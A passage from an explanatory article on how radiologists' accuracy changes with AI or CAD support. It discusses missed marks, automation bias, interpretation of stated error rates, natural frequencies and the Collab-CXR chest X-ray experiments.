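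The eye-tracking differences were much smaller than the differences in recall. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) per second with the program and 0.47 without it. On the images with false marks, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. In a passage that Hall quotes, the researchers suggest that readers missed lesions because they searched less where the program had failed to highlight the right area. But the drop amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, which seems too little to account for four or five lost cancers out of 14. Some readers probably looked at the cancer, saw no mark on it and decided against recall. The averages cannot distinguish between these explanations because they do not show whether a reader's gaze ever reached the cancer.

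Radiologists also spent longer on images with more marks. AuntMinnie reports a median reading time of 25 seconds for images without a visible mark and 34 seconds for those with four or more, though images with many marks may also be harder to read. The researchers advise manufacturers to choose thresholds that minimise missed cancers without increasing the number of marks. These aims conflict for any given program, because lowering the threshold to miss fewer cancers also adds marks.

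### Missing marks or stricter readers

Every reader did the unaided round first, so the effect of the program can't be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks, such as familiarity with this kind of test. Both main results also involve fewer recalls. Readers who had simply become more reluctant to recall women would miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, whatever the marks showed.

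In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a test set with an unusually large share of cancers. AI support lowered their sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28% and cut their reading time by 38%. Such test sets encourage radiologists to recall more patients, and AI support may curb this tendency.

By a rough calculation, general strictness could explain about 20 of the 32 percentage points by which sensitivity fell in Nottingham, and the missing marks the other 12. For healthy women with false marks, the median reader's odds of recall fell from 11:3 to 8.5:5.5, which multiplies them by about 0.42. If the same factor applied to the missed cancers, strictness alone would have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. This split is very uncertain. It rests on medians over 14 cases of each kind, and if readers recalled fewer healthy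 women because low scores reassured them, there is no reason to apply the factor to cancers that had no score.

The gaze data are some evidence against a general shift. If readers had become quicker or less careful overall, they should have looked differently at every image, but the researchers report that fixations changed only where the program was wrong. However, even the statistically significant changes were so small that similar ones elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

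The test set also made the program look far worse than it is. The program missed 35% of the cancers and put false marks on the images of 70% of the healthy women. Readers who took a missing mark as reassurance, which is reasonable in screening, were bound to do badly on this set. Hall notes that the readers had little experience with AI support, so they could hardly have recognised how unusual these error rates were. Only six healthy women were left unmarked, so the study provides little evidence about how much readers gain when the program correctly leaves a case unmarked. It is good evidence that experienced readers using the program can miss cancers they would have found alone, but the figure of 32 points should not be applied to clinical practice.

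### The 2004 forerunner

Eugenio Alberdi's group at City University in London had found a similar pattern with ImageChecker. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. ImageChecker had marked the cancer correctly in 10 of those 30, marked only other parts of the image in 11, and marked nothing in 9.

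Twenty readers judged these cases with the marks and recalled 52% of all the cancers, but only 21% of the unmarked ones. The researchers had not planned a comparison without CAD, but these figures were so low that they recruited 19 other readers to find out whether the cases were simply hard. Without marks, those readers recalled 68% of all the cancers and 46% of the ones CAD had left unmarked.

The cases were hard. Six senior readers reviewed the 30 cancers knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six were probably invisible on a mammogram. Two of these six had no recalls from the 20 readers with CAD. Of the 19 readers without CAD, six had recalled one and four had recalled the other, presumably because of something else in the image. The table leaves out all six cancers.

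| Cases | Recalled without CAD | Recalled with CAD | Odds of recall with CAD, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 correctly marked cancers | 90% | 81% | 0.47 |
| 9 cancers with marks only elsewhere | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| 5 unmarked cancers | 54% | 33% | 0.42 |
| 12 healthy women with marks | 13% | 8% | 0.58 |
| 18 healthy women without marks | 12% | 6% | 0.47 |

The largest drop in percentage points is on the unmarked cancers, but the odds of recall were about half as high with CAD in every row, including the correctly marked cancers, where the marks should have helped. This looks more like a group of readers who recalled fewer women of every kind than an effect of missing marks in particular. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Qualifications probably don't explain the lower recall, since 12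 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. However, the drop on correctly marked cancers was not statistically significant, and if it was due to chance, missing marks are the better explanation.

The earlier British trial, in which the same readers judged the same cases with and without CAD, gives more direct support to the idea that readers are reassured when marks are missing. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman when working without CAD tended to move towards "no recall" when they used it. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that these readers used the absence of marks to settle their doubts, but acknowledge that experts often change their minds on a second look anyway.

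They propose two ways in which a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may stop searching too soon and never see the lesion, or may see it and then reinterpret it as harmless because the software has not marked it. The small gaze differences in Nottingham fit the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, the reader is using a detection aid for diagnosis, which ImageChecker was not designed for.

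The readers with CAD did not notice how poorly CAD was performing. It had missed roughly 30% of the cancers in the British trial, and it missed two thirds in the new set. The researchers had deliberately hidden this by keeping the new set similar to the old ones in other respects. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Nobody told the readers which cancers they had missed, so they had little opportunity to adjust their reliance on CAD.

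### When AI support helps

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), also tracked readers' eyes, but found that AI support improved their accuracy. Twelve breast screening radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without the AI system Transpara. With Transpara, their average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, sensitivity from 81.7% to 87.2% (p = 0.06) and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1% (p = 0.46). The evidence is much stronger for the gain in AUC than for the other two. Reading time hardly changed.

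With the program, the radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and rested longer on the lesions (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), but it did not reach the lesions any sooner. The researchers' explanation, reported in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), is that the radiologists first saw the program's risk category for the whole examination, then searched as usual, and only then clicked a button to show the marks. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores probably reassured readers and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look.

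Looking at less of the breast saves effort when the program has marked the right place but is dangerous when it has not, so the net effect depends on how often the program is right. Suppose the program misses 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in Nottingham. This lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which readers offset if their sensitivity on the other 90% rises by 3.6 points. If the program misses 35% of cancers, as Lunit's did in the Nottingham set, sensitivity on the rest would have to rise by 17 points. The 5.5-point overall rise with Transpara suggests that the gains can outweigh the losses in a more ordinary mix of cases.

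In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, contrasts the Nottingham study with another published in *Radiology* a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. Pesapane attributes the difference to the human reader rather than the algorithm. But much of it arises simply because the Nottingham figure covers only cancers that the program missed, whereas a detection rate covers all cancers, most of which a good program marks.

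Neither eye-tracking study used a realistic share of cancers. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. Without marks, readers in screening may therefore have lower sensitivity than these test sets suggest, so true marks could help them more. They may also stop searching an unmarked image sooner.

### Who accepts false output

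The Nottingham readers were all experienced, and false marks did not increase their recalls. Less experienced readers can respond quite differently. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers judge 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without a program that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall that can rupture). The readers were three residents (doctors in specialist training) with a year or less in neuroradiology, three qualified radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Ten of the scans had a false mark. The readers first saw five examples in which the program was right, and in the test they looked at its marks before the scan itself.

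The residents rated 63.3% of the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm when they read without the program (19 of 30 ratings), but only 23.3% when they read with it (seven of 30). The qualified radiologists' rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the neuroradiologists' rate stayed at 63.3%. The residents also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false marks with the program, compared with nine without it.

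But the residents had the most to gain from true marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the program, while the other two groups already found at least 94% alone. Whether the residents relied on it too much depends on how common aneurysms are. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of patients have one and that a program detects 91.2% of them with a specificity of 83.5%. The program would then mark about 18 of every 1,000 patients correctly and about 162 falsely, so one marked patient in ten would have an aneurysm. (Kim and colleagues give the predictive value as 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true to false marks.) If residents behaved as they did in the experiment, they would find about six more aneurysms and recommend about 65 more follow-up scans, though this estimate is rough because each group had only three readers. The extra scans may be acceptable for a condition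 that can kill, but readers warned that false marks can also lead to invasive tests.

The experiment did not include missed aneurysms, but many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss. A missing mark would be most misleading to readers with this attitude.

Two of the radiologists gave legal risk as another reason for accepting marks. They said they would feel bound to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. A related experiment with chest X-rays tested whether radiologists defer more to AI when its results stay on record. Five radiologists judged 90 images, first alone and then with results they believed came from AI. The experimenters had made up these results and made 12 of them wrong. In one session the radiologists believed the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another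 that they would be deleted.

| Wrong AI result | Error rate alone | Result to be deleted | Result kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Abnormal" on 8 healthy patients | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| "Normal" on 4 patients with cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Radiologists were somewhat more likely to follow false alarms when a record was kept (p = 0.03). The difference for missed cancers could be due to chance. Both differences were small compared with the effect of the wrong results themselves, which misled radiologists even when they expected no record to be kept. The unaided session always came first, as in Nottingham, but a general shift towards fewer recommendations cannot explain these results because errors rose in both directions. The experiment was artificial in that the radiologists knew no real patient or lawsuit was involved.

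Wrong output can also mislead experienced specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. It was right on the first ten, to build trust, and wrong on 12 of the next 40. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the radiologists' average experience with mammograms.

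| Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most inclined to follow suggestions that were too high. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, so deferring to it would have seemed sensible to them.

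The study had no readings without AI, so the last two columns compare different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade to begin with. Some of the errors would have happened without AI. A later experiment led by Pesapane included unaided readings and found a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, with 30% of the AI's categories shifted by one step. When the advice came before their own reading, wrong advice misled them in 36.1% of cases. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced pair and 30.0% for the most experienced.

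In the same experiment, giving their own category first, as in second-reader use, did almost nothing to protect the radiologists from wrong advice. When they saw the wrong category afterwards, they still changed a correct answer in 33.9% of cases.

### Checking a mark and checking its absence

False marks did little harm in Nottingham and missing marks did a lot, because missing marks are harder to check. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, that a reader can quickly check a marked region by looking at it. To check for a missing mark, the reader has to search the whole image, as they would without the program, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the few images that need this from the thousands that do not.

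Extra checking is also much less likely to find cancer in unflagged women than in flagged ones. In the invented screening example with the higher threshold, one flagged woman in 23 has cancer, compared with one unflagged woman in about 1,800. A reader would therefore have to search the images of about 1,800 unflagged women with extra care for one chance to correct the program. Reading unmarked images faster is thus partly a rational use of limited attention, as Alberdi and colleagues concede. It becomes over-reliance when the reader drops a suspicion that the image supports, or skips so much of the search that obvious cancers go unseen. Hall advises radiologists to keep up full scrutiny when nothing is marked. That is sound advice, but the effort hardly ever produces a visible benefit, and whether training can sustain it is a separate question.

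Looking at the marked place helps only readers who can recognise a false finding. Of the ten false marks in the aneurysm study, five lay on loops in a vessel and three on an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off. Neuroradiologists know these look-alikes well, and the marks did not mislead them. A resident with six months' experience can look at the same place, remain unsure and follow the mark. *The message matters*, a paper on search experiments with CAD, also reports from earlier work that wrong cues increase false alarms, and that cues that fail to highlight a cancer increase misses above the level without CAD. False and missing marks can both mislead, and how much they differ in this depends on the reader.

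Dratsch's result does not fit this account well. Very experienced radiologists could see the wrong suggestion and check it against the mammogram, and the interface offered a heat map, yet they gave the right category less than half the time. A likely reason is that a BI-RADS category is a conclusion about the image rather than a claim about one spot. To check it, the radiologist has to grade the mammogram again, and often no single feature proves that it belongs one category lower. Sánchez similarly argues that checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as working it out.

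If this is right, adding a location should make false output easier to reject. The chest X-ray experiment supports this only weakly. In a further session with the results kept on file, a box outlined the suspicious region on each image labelled "abnormal". The radiologists still accepted 80.5% of the false alarms, compared with 86.0% without the box, and the difference could be due to chance. Healthy chests that already looked abnormal to half of the radiologists may have been too ambiguous to judge correctly even on a closer look.

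### When the reference standard is in doubt

All these experiments count an AI result as wrong if it disagrees with the reference standard, which is the diagnosis the researchers treat as true. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much the choice of reference standard matters. Fifty-one high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without an AI classifier whose results were deliberately wrong for 15 of them. The researchers scored the same answers twice, once against the labels in a public image collection and once against the judgments of a panel of one radiologist and two residents.

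The AI raised the students' accuracy, measured against the public labels, from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002). However, the panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and most of the apparent benefit came from these. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's verdict rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.

Measured over-reliance changed as well. Students agreed with a wrong AI result in 15.6% of their answers when judged by the public labels. Leaving out the indeterminate images lowered this to 11.4%, and using the panel's verdict on the remaining 27 lowered it to 7.8%. The second drop came from five images that the public collection labelled healthy and the panel judged arthritic. The AI had reported arthritis on three of them, so 101 answers that had counted as over-reliance became correct. It had reported a healthy knee on the other two, so 51 answers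 that had counted as correct became over-reliance.

The kind of error also depended on how the indeterminate knees were scored, although the students' choices were the same. If those knees count as healthy, the students accepted a false alarm in 247 of the 354 cases of over-reliance, and if they count as arthritic, the students accepted a missed case in all 533.

The panel's verdict is not necessarily closer to the truth. Its members agreed only weakly before they discussed the images, and they graded more severely than the public collection did. We also can't infer much from high-school students about how often radiologists over-rely on AI. But the scoring problem can arise with any readers, and it affects the radiology experiments to different degrees. The Nottingham team relied on pathology or three years of follow-up, so its missed cancers were certainly cancers, although some may not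 have been visible on the mammogram. In the aneurysm study, two senior neuroradiologists set the reference standard from the same kind of scan that the readers saw, and a more definitive test was available for only one patient. The BI-RADS experiments are the most vulnerable because the boundaries between neighbouring categories are not sharp. When the supposedly wrong advice was only one category away from the reference, some radiologists who agreed with it may have had a defensible reading.

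## Radiologists asked to interpret a system's stated error rates

The readers in the Nottingham and London experiments did not know how often the software would be wrong. One remedy is to show readers the sensitivity and specificity figures that manufacturers already publish, but this helps only if readers can work out from them how likely cancer is when the software flags a mammogram, and when it does not. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, tested whether radiologists can do this.

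The researchers recruited 28 radiologists at the 2018 and 2019 meetings of the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago. Three were mammography specialists, and the rest worked in other branches of radiology or were still in training. Each radiologist saw four pieces of information on a screen: the prevalence of breast cancer in a group of women, the hit rate (sensitivity) of a hypothetical CAD system, its false alarm rate (false-positive rate), and its result for one woman's mammogram. Without seeing the mammogram itself, they used a slider to estimate the percentage chance that she had cancer.

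The prevalence was 0.5% or 5%, and the false alarm rate was 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95%. Some radiologists were told that the system's hit rate was 100%, and the rest were told it was 95%. Each radiologist answered 20 questions, one for each combination of prevalence, false alarm rate and positive or negative verdict, because they didn't have time for more.

Suppose the prevalence is 0.5% and the system's hit rate is 95%. Of 100,000 women, 500 have cancer, and the system flags 475 of them. If the false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 healthy women, so a flagged woman's chance of having cancer is 475 / 5,450, or 8.7%. If the false alarm rate is 95%, it flags 94,525 healthy women, and the chance is 475 / 95,000, or 0.5%. A flag from the second system doesn't change the chance of cancer, because the system flags 95% of women whether or not they have it.

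### What the radiologists answered

The radiologists' estimates were on average 30 percentage points too high and had a standard deviation of 31 points. Experience and specialty made no significant difference, though the study included only three mammography specialists, too few to detect an effect of specialty.

The average error is less informative than how the estimates changed with the figures on the screen. The correct answers average only about 5% and exceed 20% only for a positive verdict with 5% prevalence and a 5% false alarm rate. Almost any careless answer is therefore an overestimate, and someone who set the slider at random would be about 45 points too high on average.

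Prevalence had no significant effect on the radiologists' estimates, though it should have had a large one. After a positive verdict, the correct answer averages about 18% at the higher prevalence and 3% at the lower. The estimates were higher when the verdict was positive, and the false alarm rate affected them only in that case.

Branch and colleagues count this last result among the radiologists' errors, but it is a minor one. If the hit rate is 100%, a negative verdict rules out cancer whatever the false alarm rate. If the hit rate is 95%, a negative verdict is less reassuring when the system has more false alarms, but the difference is small. Increasing the false alarm rate from 5% to 95% raises the probability of cancer after a negative verdict from 0.03% to 0.5% at the lower prevalence, and from 0.3% to 5% at the higher, so ignoring the false alarm rate here produces an error of at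 most about five percentage points.

The radiologists' answers are harder to excuse when the hit rate was 100% and the verdict was negative. If a system flags every cancer and has not flagged a woman, she does not have cancer, yet the radiologists still put her chance of having it above zero. Some may have rejected the premise, since no real program finds every cancer, or been reluctant to move the slider all the way to zero. Other health professionals have trouble with negative results too. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies, including one in which 56% of participants thought disease more likely after a negative test than before it.

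### Two familiar errors that do not explain the answers

Psychologists usually attribute such overestimates to one of two errors. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to prevalence. The inverse fallacy means confusing the chance of a positive result if the woman has cancer with the chance of cancer if the result is positive. A radiologist who commits the inverse fallacy sees a hit rate of 95% and concludes that a flagged woman has a 95% chance of cancer.

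The table shows the result of each error at a prevalence of 0.5%. For base-rate neglect, it shows the extreme case, in which a radiologist treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the verdict.

| Hit rate, false alarm rate and verdict | Correct answer | Prevalence ignored | Inverse fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 5%, positive | 8.7% | 95% | 95% |
| 95%, 95%, positive | 0.5% | 50% | 95% |
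| 95%, 5%, negative | 0.03% | 5% | 5% |
| 95%, 95%, negative | 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 100%, any of the five rates, negative | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the inverse fallacy, the false alarm rate would not affect the radiologists' answers after a positive verdict, but it did. If they ignored prevalence, the false alarm rate would matter just as much after a negative verdict for those who saw the 95% hit rate, and Branch and colleagues found no such effect. Both errors lead to the correct answer of zero in the last row, so neither explains why the radiologists gave higher answers there. Both may still have contributed, and the radiologists clearly gave prevalence too little weight, but they must also have been doing something else.

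Doctors may overestimate the probability of cancer because they dread missing a tumour. Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, tested this with 23 lay people. Some judged mammograms, some judged whether a driver was drunk from a breathalyser result, and some judged whether a drone had spotted a sniper. With the same figures, the average overestimate was 33 points in all three settings, so caution specific to cancer is unlikely to be the main reason. Unfamiliar terms do not explain the overestimates either, at least for these participants, because the experimenters explained each term and checked that everyone understood it. In the four experiments, the figures on the screen and their combinations accounted for only about 30% to 45% of the variation in the answers. Much of the rest may come from guesswork or differences between people.

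### From estimates to recall decisions

Radiologists in a clinic decide whether to recall a woman and don't have to state the probability that she has cancer. Branch and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 25 lay people, mostly in their twenties, who estimated the chance of cancer in some blocks of questions and decided on recall in others. The experimenters first explained the benefits and harms of a correct or mistaken recall and let the participants weigh them.

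The participants overestimated the chance of cancer by 37 percentage points on average. They recalled 83% of the women after a positive verdict and 38% after a negative one, or 61% overall. They also recalled many women whose chance of cancer was zero.

High recall rates can be reasonable if missing a cancer is bad enough. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that finding one cancer is worth 30 false recalls. Someone who knew the correct probabilities would then recall the woman in 12 of the 20 conditions with a positive verdict (60%) and in one of the 20 with a negative verdict (5%). If finding a cancer were worth 200 false recalls, the rates would be 100% and 20%. No value produces both 83% and 38%. Caution could justify the recalls after positive verdicts, but not so many after negative ones.

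The participants' estimates accounted for about half of the variation in their recall decisions. Branch and colleagues take this as a sign that misjudged probabilities affect decisions, but acknowledge that some third process might cause both. They did not ask the radiologists to make recall decisions, so it is only a hypothesis that radiologists' decisions follow their estimates in the same way.

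### Would radiologists do better with an image?

The task was very different from reading mammograms. Branch and colleagues left out the image because they could not otherwise have separated the effect of the stated figures from the effect of what the radiologist saw. In practice, the image is the radiologist's main evidence, and a radiologist can dismiss a mark by looking at the spot, without calculating anything. The participants were conference visitors with a few minutes to spare, who took about 40 seconds per question and received no feedback. Most of the hypothetical systems had false alarm rates that would make a modern program impossible to sell.

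Radiologists' decisions suggest that they handle prevalence better than their stated probabilities imply. The Plano radiologists rejected nearly all of ImageChecker's marks, and they would be unlikely to do that if they thought a typical mark meant a 30% chance of cancer. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two groups of radiologists who read the same 758 mammograms without AI. The first group flagged 34% of them during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. The second group flagged 59% when the mammograms were part of a test set in which half the women had cancer. Readers should flag more mammograms when cancer is more common, but the second group also knew that no patient would suffer from a false recall.

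Readers probably learn this strictness from daily experience of false marks rather than from published figures, and what they learn applies to one program at one threshold. The results of Branch and colleagues are concerning when a hospital buys a new program or changes the threshold, because readers may at first have only the stated error rates to guide them.

Doctors may also start from the wrong prevalence if nobody tells them the right one. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024) surveyed 414 doctors. Their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer in a case description, before any test, was 10%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.2%. Radiologists who read screening mammograms every day should do better, but the survey shows that doctors need to be told the prevalence as well as the sensitivity and specificity.

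### Other ways to state error rates

Sensitivity and specificity are poor tools for this purpose even when doctors know what the words mean. In the studies that Whiting and colleagues reviewed, between 76% and 88% of doctors chose the correct definition of sensitivity. When health professionals had to combine it with specificity and prevalence, between 0% and 61% answered correctly. Training since then does not seem to have solved the problem. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026), Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight such problems, with all figures in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did no better than the students. The 19 senior physicians and specialists did better than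 the 11 residents, but these groups were small.

The best-tested alternative is natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* (2023) defines as "frequency counts that preserve base rates". The calculation follows a single group of people throughout. If the prevalence is 0.5%, the hit rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is 5%, then five of 1,000 women have cancer, and the system flags all five of them and about 50 of the 995 others. The reader can see that five of the about 55 flagged women, or 9%, have cancer.

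*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) describes an experiment on a screening test for colon cancer. The correct answer was about 5%, but the 24 physicians who received the figures as probabilities gave answers from 1% to 99%. Of another 24 who received natural frequencies, 16 answered correctly. A randomised trial in the review by Whiting and colleagues also tested diagrams. Adding a diagram raised the share of correct answers from 23% to 68% with probabilities, and from 48% to 73% with natural frequencies. A good diagram may therefore help at least as much as changing percentages to counts.

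Branch and colleagues showed counts such as "5 in 1000" beside the decimals and called them natural frequencies, but separate counts for each rate do not preserve the base rate. A false alarm rate of "50 in 1000" refers to 1,000 healthy women and a hit rate of "950 in 1000" to 1,000 women with cancer, so the reader still has to combine both with the base rate. Their result is not evidence that radiologists would fail with true natural frequencies.

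Stating predictive values would spare the reader the calculation. An experiment with mock jurors suggests that lay people respond to such figures. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that when a radiologist and an AI had both missed a brain bleed, 50% of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with 34% of those who learned that only 1% of the AI's negative results were wrong. However, the jurors were judging blame, and such a figure can be too reassuring. In breast screening with a prevalence of 0.5%, a program that never flagged anyone would be wrong in only 0.5% of its negative results but would miss every cancer. Readers also need to know the share of cancers missed.

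Readers may understand a figure better and still accept the software's errors. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) had 50 lay people judge photographs of skin lesions with an AI that reported its confidence in different formats. Only participants who saw the confidence as counts ("in 100 samples like this") were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was more confident. When the AI contradicted them and was wrong, they still switched in 57% of cases, compared with 44% among participants who saw no confidence figure. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the counts clearly did not prevent over-reliance.

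Describing prevalence in words seems even less reliable. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, told 46 lay people that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe, with six locally acquired cases. Participants then diagnosed patients from symptoms, before and after seeing an AI's advice. They chose dengue less often than a cold, but it still made up about a quarter of their first answers, by the study's fitted odds. When the AI had learned from data with far too many dengue cases, they chose dengue increasingly often during the experiment, even in the answers they gave before seeing its advice. Users may thus pick up a false idea of prevalence from the software.

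A CAD program's error rates would probably be most useful to radiologists as counts for the hospital's own patients. In the invented screening example at the higher threshold, the counts would be 1,040 women flagged out of 10,000, 45 of them with cancer, and 8,960 not flagged, five of them with cancer. The hospital would have to update these counts whenever it changed the threshold or began screening a different population. None of the format experiments involved radiologists reading images, so whether such counts would improve their recall decisions is untested.

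Even correct counts describe only the average flagged or unflagged woman. They can help a radiologist decide how strict to be in general, but a program may do much worse on faint distortions than on calcifications. The radiologist Nina Kottler tells Knowable Magazine in *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that a program may also do much worse on scans in which the patient moved. Branch and colleagues suggest that the system could also state the probability of cancer for each mammogram, which the radiologist would still have to combine with what the image shows.

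## Combining an AI's probability with one's own judgment: the Collab-CXR experiments

The economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Tobias Salz and the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar tested how well radiologists combine an AI's probability of disease with their own reading of a chest X-ray. *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes their public dataset, Collab-CXR, in detail.

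### The experiment and its average result

The participants were 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools before. The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. For each possible finding, they used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up.

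Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), the X-ray with AI probabilities, and the X-ray with both. The probabilities came from CheXpert, a deep learning model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The model used no patient history, and it gave a percentage for each finding without marking a location on the image. Before they started, the radiologists saw the model's accuracy figures and 50 example X-rays with its output.

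The team used three experimental designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients' cases each and never saw the same patient twice, so they had no earlier reading to remember. In the second, the Vinmec radiologists read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. With the second and third designs, the team could compare the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

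Most chest findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York set the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it exceeded 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with this panel.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, concentrate on two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something other than air fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. CheXpert, the AI, outperformed 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Patient history, however, reduced the average error by 4%. Readings with the AI took about 4% longer.

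Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The radiologists' estimates improved when the AI's probability was near zero and got worse when it was in the middle of the range. A radiologist who combined two sources of information correctly would not lose accuracy, on average, from seeing the second one, so the losses suggest that the radiologists made mistakes in combining the AI's probability with their own judgment.

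Radiologists' recommendations also shifted with the AI's confidence. In *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up Recommendations in Chest Radiography*, a student project on the same data, Patel compared readings with history alone to readings with history and AI. With the AI, the odds of recommending treatment or follow-up were 56% higher when its confidence was at or above the median and 12% lower when it was below.

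### Too little weight on the AI

In logarithms, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes an addition, and Agarwal and colleagues give each term a weight:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds from own reading)

A radiologist who updates correctly has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio for patients who look like the current one. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance automation neglect.

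Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an opacity at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then reports a high probability. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to the radiologist, the AI reports that probability 16 times as often when there is an opacity as when there isn't. The radiologist should therefore multiply the odds by 16, which gives 16 to 4, or 80%. With *b* = 0.25 and *d* = 1, the radiologist instead multiplies them by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and arrives at odds of 2 to 4, or 33%.

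### Counting the same evidence twice

The other error is using a likelihood ratio that treats the AI's assessment as independent of the radiologist's own. Both are based on the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account part of what the AI reports. Agarwal and colleagues call this error "signal dependence neglect".

In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that appears in 100 of the patients, 50 of whom have the disease, so starts from 50%. The AI gives 30%. Across all patients, that output is evidence for the disease, because only 10% of them have it. An output of 30% is about 3.9 times as common among the sick as among the healthy. A radiologist who multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 3.9 arrives at 79%.

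But the AI has processed the same shadow, and its output for patients with such a shadow is usually higher than 30%. Suppose it gives 30% to 10 of the 50 patients who have both the shadow and the disease, and to 20 of the 50 who have the shadow but not the disease. The correct probability for this patient is then 10 in 30, or 33%. The AI's output raised the radiologist's estimate when it should have lowered it.

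The radiologists in the experiment made this kind of mistake. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their average estimate rose, although correct updating would have lowered it.

### How well the model fits

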